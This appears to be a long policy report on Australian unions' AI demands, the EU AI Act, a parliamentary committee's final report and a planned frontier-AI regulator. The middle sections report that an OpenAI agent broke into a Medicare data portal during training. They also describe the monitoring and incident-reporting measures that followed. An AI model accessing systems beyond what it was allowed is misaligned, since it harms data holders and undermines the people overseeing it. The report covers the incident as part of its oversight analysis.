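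A German study is less favourable to the unions. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes analysed workplace surveys from 2016 and 2017 and found that workplaces with a works council had less digital technology than comparable ones without. But where many people did physically demanding jobs, the councils seemed to encourage it. This makes sense if workers welcome a machine that lifts boxes but are wary of software that might replace or monitor them. The study also suggests that employers' fear of slower adoption has some basis in offices, where much of the new AI is going.

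Codetermination, the legal right of workers to share in company decisions, seems to have little effect on firms overall. In a 2022 research review, Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer found that it had zero or small positive effects on workers and firms. They also studied national reforms between the 1960s and the 2010s and found no effect on the wider economy. One of their explanations is that these laws give workers little real authority. The review is therefore more reassuring about consultation and other modest rights than about a true veto.

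Australia has a few examples of its own, including the enterprise agreement at Cbus, a superannuation fund. *Australian Finance Sector's Significant AI Initiative* describes the agreement, which runs until June 2027 and requires Cbus to consult staff about the effects of generative AI and notify those whose roles it significantly changes. Cbus has close ties to unions, so its managers probably needed less persuading than most, and their experience may not predict how a reluctant employer would behave.

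### The European Union's rules for AI in employment

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes many AI systems used in employment as high-risk. They include software for choosing job applicants, deciding on promotions and dismissals, allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance. Rosa's scoring system would almost certainly qualify, but the assistant replacing Mina probably would not, because it answers customers and makes no decisions about staff. The Act therefore addresses unexplained decisions much more than job losses.

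Developers of high-risk systems must test and document them and reduce the risk of bias. An employer that uses such a system must assign a competent person with real authority to oversee it, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. The employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using the system on them. Someone significantly harmed by a decision can ask the employer to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. National authorities enforce these duties, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

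The EU AI Act provides a regulator and a right to an explanation, but it only requires employers to inform workers. Australian awards already require employers to discuss major changes with them. Many European workers have stronger consultation rights under other laws. The GDPR lets people contest significant decisions made solely by software and have a person intervene, but it protects them less when a manager has taken a real part in the decision.

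EU countries also had until 2 December 2026 to adopt new rules for people who work through digital platforms. A platform must have a human decide whether to suspend or terminate a worker's account, and must answer a request for review within two weeks.

The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical and safety reasons. Its duties for high-risk employment systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. The delay somewhat supports the Productivity Commission's view that a broad AI law is hard to put into practice. With the duties delayed, Australia also can't yet learn from Europe whether they make hiring fairer or slow the adoption of AI.

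## What did the government and the committee do in response?

In November 2026 the federal government promised a regulator for frontier AI companies and published a non-binding draft guide for employers. The committee then recommended that the government encourage employers to consult earlier. None of this gives workers a new enforceable right. Much of it was also under way before the ACTU gave evidence, so it was not simply a response to the unions.

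### The standards and the Medicare breach

In July, a month before Parliament created the committee, the government announced its mandatory Australian Standards for AI but had not settled who would have to comply with them.

By then, an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal, though the government didn't know it. The breach happened on 18 June, and OpenAI reported it in September. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that this was too slow, according to Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The portal holds Medicare statistics, and the information the agent took has since been made public, so the direct harm seems to have been small. But it isn't clear that the breach broke any Australian law, so the government had a good reason to write one that covers such breaches.

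The government commissioned a rapid review of the breach in September, separate from the committee's inquiry. The committee also took up the breach at its October hearing, where OpenAI's Jason Kwon said the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model goes online in a way it shouldn't. Kwon also said OpenAI would support compulsory reporting of similar incidents, though few employers have been as open to compulsory consultation.

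The committee's letter to Albanese a week later included several security proposals, described in Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia.

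The committee proposed that condition about three weeks before Donnelly appeared. It resembles the ACTU's demand that protections come before frontier training, but its purpose was national security. A company could give the security agencies all its models without doing anything for a bank worker whose employer was using one.

### The regulator announced on 10 November

Albanese announced the regulator in the week after the ACTU's appearance and presented it as a response to the Medicare breach. It will enforce the standards against all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, but it needs legislation first.

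Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists three main obligations. Companies must allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. Associated Press adds that they must identify and manage serious risks, and that reportable incidents include "misaligned behavior", where a model acts against its developer's intentions.

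The Medicare breach shows why the controls have to cover development. Kwon's description of the new monitoring suggests that the agent got into the portal during training, so a rule that applied only to finished products might not have covered it. A duty to notify rapidly would have informed the government sooner only if OpenAI had detected the breach sooner or had delayed reporting it.

The government has promised financial penalties but has not said how large they will be. The amount matters because a fine of a few million dollars would be a minor expense for a company like Google.

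On the same day, the government released the 18 recommendations of its breach review and accepted all of them. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review recommends that officials consider time limits for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents, but it sets no rule or start date. It also recommends that they consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules. Having accepted these recommendations, the government could still consider the measures and drop them. Albanese has gone further than the review on incident reporting, saying that the standards will require it.

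### Would the regulator have any power over employers?

As announced, almost none. A bank that buys access to a frontier model isn't a frontier AI company, and neither is a supermarket chain.

If the voice assistant replacing Mina and her 39 colleagues ran on an OpenAI model, the regulator could make OpenAI submit the model for evaluation and report if the model started breaking into other systems. The regulator couldn't make the bank talk to Mina before signing the contract or find her another job. The Fair Work Commission would still decide those questions under the rules it applies now.

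Rosa, the warehouse worker with the low score, would get even less. Her employer's software divides one number by another and may not use a frontier model at all, in which case the regulator would have no company to regulate.

The word "deployment" in the announcement could cause confusion. When the ACTU talks about harmful deployment, it means employers using AI on their staff. But in a rule for developers, the word more naturally refers to releasing a model and keeping it secure once customers are using it.

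The incident rule would also not cover most of what the unions complained about. It applies to AI that acts against its developer's intentions, but a rostering system that cuts people's shifts, or a camera that counts toilet breaks, is usually doing what it was built and bought to do. The harm comes from the goal the employer chose, which no evaluation of the model would find.

Independent evaluators could help workers indirectly by testing whether a model marks down applicants with foreign names, so that employers would know about the problem before buying the model for hiring. There is no bill yet, so the unions can still argue that the duty to manage "serious risks" should cover discrimination or job losses. That would go against the direction of government policy, though, because the government has already rejected a single AI framework for the whole economy, and Xinhua describes the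 new body as a "targeted" regulator.

### The ACTU's welcome

The ACTU responded warmly in a release the same day. Its assistant secretary, Joseph Mitchell, congratulated Albanese on "decisive action" and called the government a world leader in digital protections. The ACTU said that since 2024 unions had been calling for legislated protections backed by a regulator.

The unions had asked for independent audits, incident reporting and a regulator that could penalise AI companies, and the government has now promised something close to each. They have a fair claim to part of the credit, but it is unclear whether their campaign led to the promises. Albanese gave the breach as his reason, and OpenAI itself supported a reporting rule.

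Later in the same release, the ACTU said workers' rights must also deal with companies that use AI "to cut jobs, intensify work, and degrade job quality". Donnelly had asked the committee for a regulator that would oversee AI in workplaces. This one won't, which the ACTU didn't mention in the release. Many of the ACTU's affiliates are also affiliated with the Labor Party, so it had reasons to praise a Labor Prime Minister in public and press for the rest in private.

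### The draft guide for employers

Two days later, on 12 November, the government published the part of its November response aimed at employers, a draft *Best Practice Guide on the Adoption of AI in the Workplace*. The voluntary guide sets out eight principles, illustrated with case studies. The public has until 27 January 2027 to comment. This 11-week period is far longer than the committee allowed for submissions, although it includes the summer holidays.

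The guide is voluntary, so an employer that disregards it faces no penalty. Mina's bank could endorse all eight principles on its website and still tell her about the voice assistant only after signing the contract. The Fair Work Commission would judge the bank by its award or enterprise agreement, which applies with or without the guide.

A guide can still help employers that mean well but don't know where to start, which probably includes many small businesses. A worked example of how another firm introduced a rostering tool may do them more good than a penalty.

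Where unions are strong enough, they could write the guide into enterprise agreements, so that breaching the guide would also breach the agreement. The wording would need to be specific enough for a tribunal to apply, and principles often aren't.

If the final guide warns employers about excessive workloads or constant monitoring, it could also be relevant in a safety prosecution, as Safe Work Australia's guidance can be.

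### The committee's final report

The committee's final report contains more than 40 recommendations. The news site Dynamic Business highlights two on jobs and work, but it covers only some of the recommendations, so there may be others on the topic.

The committee's first recommendation was that the government encourage earlier, genuine consultation between employers and workers before AI tools are introduced. It had heard that staff often feel management imposes AI on them rather than offering it as a tool.

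The verb "encourage" is weak enough that the government could carry out the recommendation by finishing the guide it had published 12 days earlier. The committee was tougher on copyright, where it wanted a mechanism to help creators get paid when AI companies train on their work, with penalties for companies that don't comply.

The recommendation's timing is weak too, if Dynamic Business has paraphrased it closely. The unions want consultation before an employer decides to use AI, which may be many months before the tool goes live. If Mina's bank chose its voice assistant in March, signed the contract in April, told staff in May and switched the assistant on in September, it would have consulted before the tool went live, which the award already requires. The recommendation would add more where the award requires nothing, for example if an employer brought in monitoring software that didn't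 count as a major change.

In 2025, the Labor majority on the House of Representatives committee had been firmer about early consultation. The joint committee's leaders aimed for cross-party agreement, and the Coalition is usually closer to employers on workplace law. The committee may have chosen a softer verb to get that agreement, though that is a guess.

In Recommendation 44, the committee asked the government to work with unions and industry to help organisations get productivity gains from AI, for both the business and its workers, "especially for Small and Medium Enterprises". It had found that smaller firms wanted to use AI more but lacked the money and capacity. In a related recommendation, it called for programs and awareness campaigns to show businesses the potential benefits.

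This gives unions a place in the discussions that they would not have had by default. It also includes the principle that workers should share in the gains, but it doesn't specify how, whether through pay, shorter hours or a promise of retraining, and an employer could keep all the savings without breaking any rule.

Business seems comfortable with the result. Simon Crow, a director at the payroll company ADP, told Dynamic Business that the recommendations highlighted the importance of consulting employees and building skills. He cited ADP research in which 44 per cent of Australian workers used AI several times a week, but only 13 per cent expected it to have a positive effect on their job responsibilities in the coming year. Some of the other 87 per cent presumably expect no change, but the finding still fits the unions' evidence about lack of trust, and it comes from a company that sells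 software to employers.

Technology executives also welcomed the report. In Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*, several called it a solid start, provided the government acts on it. Employers' groups had fought the House committee's proposals on consultation, calling them a union veto. That objection would be hard to make against this report, which recommends only encouraging consultation.

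Much of the rest of the report is about infrastructure and AI companies. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* says the committee supported building data centres and training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do the training and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. The reserved capacity partly meets the ACTU's demand for sovereign AI. The committee also backed the safety regulator, noting that Albanese had already announced it, and repeated its call for a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. A permanent committee could help the unions because they could bring it new evidence about workplaces without waiting for another inquiry.

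### Pocock's dissent

David Pocock, the independent senator who had complained about the vetting of the October letter, wrote a 69-page dissenting report. CPA's *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper, quotes him as saying the major parties had put the interests of foreign AI companies ahead of Australians'. He said the committee's recommendations did not address some issues of fundamental concern to the community at all and were too weak on others.

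Pocock said Australians were "already losing their jobs to AI" and warned of more people being "unemployed for longer". Some people probably have lost jobs to AI, but national statistics don't yet show this happening on a large scale.

According to CPA, Pocock wants a 5 per cent levy on data centres' revenue and a pause on approving new ones until there are strict rules on their energy use and on consulting local communities. On copyright, Pocock wants the government to leave the law alone, enforce it and help creators strike licensing deals. CPA's article mentions no proposal on consultation, monitoring or automated decisions at work, and a levy on data centres wouldn't change how employers use the software that runs in them. So even the committee's sharpest critic seems to have fought mainly over data centres and copyright.

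### Where the unions' demands stood after the final report

The committee's recommendations are now with the government, and none is law. The government took about sixteen months to respond to the 2024 Senate inquiry. At that pace it would respond to this one in March 2028, about a year after it plans to legislate for AI developers. It may well move faster this time, since it announced the regulator before the committee had finished, but the measures it has hurried are those on AI companies.

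The table compares the unions' main demands, made at the inquiry and in the ACTU's earlier policies, with what the government has announced and what the committee reportedly recommended. "Absent" means that neither includes a rule on the subject, even if the draft guide encourages employers to act on it.

| Union demand | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can penalise AI companies | Announced on 10 November; needs legislation | Proposed |
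| Rules in place before frontier training in Australia | Mandatory standards announced; the committee also wants conditions on training | Proposed |
| Investment in domestic AI | The committee recommends reserving computing capacity for domestic use | Proposed, in part |
| Payment when AI companies train on people's work | The committee recommends a mechanism with penalties, but employers usually own what their staff produce | Proposed, for copyright owners |
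| Consultation before an employer decides to use AI | The committee recommends encouraging consultation before tools go live | Voluntary |
| A regulator for AI in workplaces | The planned regulator covers developers only | Absent |
| Compulsory AI implementation agreements | No rule | Absent |
| Limits on monitoring workers | No new federal rule | Absent |
| Human review of decisions about workers | No new right; the privacy disclosure rules starting on 10 December come from an earlier law | Absent |
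| A pause on complex automated decisions in government | No pause | Absent |
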